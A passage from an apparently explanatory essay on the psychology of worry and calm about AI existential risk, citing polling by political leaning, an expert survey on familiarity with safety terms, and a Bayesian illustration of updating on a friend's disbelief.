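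Some evidence suggests that worry about AI doom depends on more than the facts about AI. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* (2026), the share of American liberals who were concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026. Among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through the same three years of AI progress, so politics, or the media they follow, must account for some of the difference. But the figures don't show whether liberals have become too worried or conservatives have not become worried enough, since alarming news also spreads quickly when it is true.

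### Explaining calm

People who aren't worried about AI have psychological histories too. Some earn a great deal of money by building it, and others would find the possibility of AI doom too unpleasant to think about. *AI as a psychosocial singularity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people's thinking becomes more distorted the closer they get to the centre of AI development and AI safety, and applies this to those who worship AI as well as those who dread it.

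Lack of knowledge is another possible cause of calm. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts about their beliefs and their familiarity with AI safety terms, such as "scalable oversight", which covers ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can't easily check. Of the experts who knew that term, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off the AI", compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. Experts more familiar with safety terms also tended to agree less that people overstate catastrophic risks, though the correlation was modest (-0.23). Learning about the subject may make experts more worried, or experts who are already worried may be more likely to learn about it.

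The arithmetic from the invented example also applies to calm people. If the probability of doom again starts at 20%, the good judge's disbelief lowers it to about 6%. Suppose a different friend likes to feel safe, and would disbelieve in doom with probability 0.9 if it weren't coming and 0.6 if it were. This friend's disbelief lowers the probability of doom only to about 14%.
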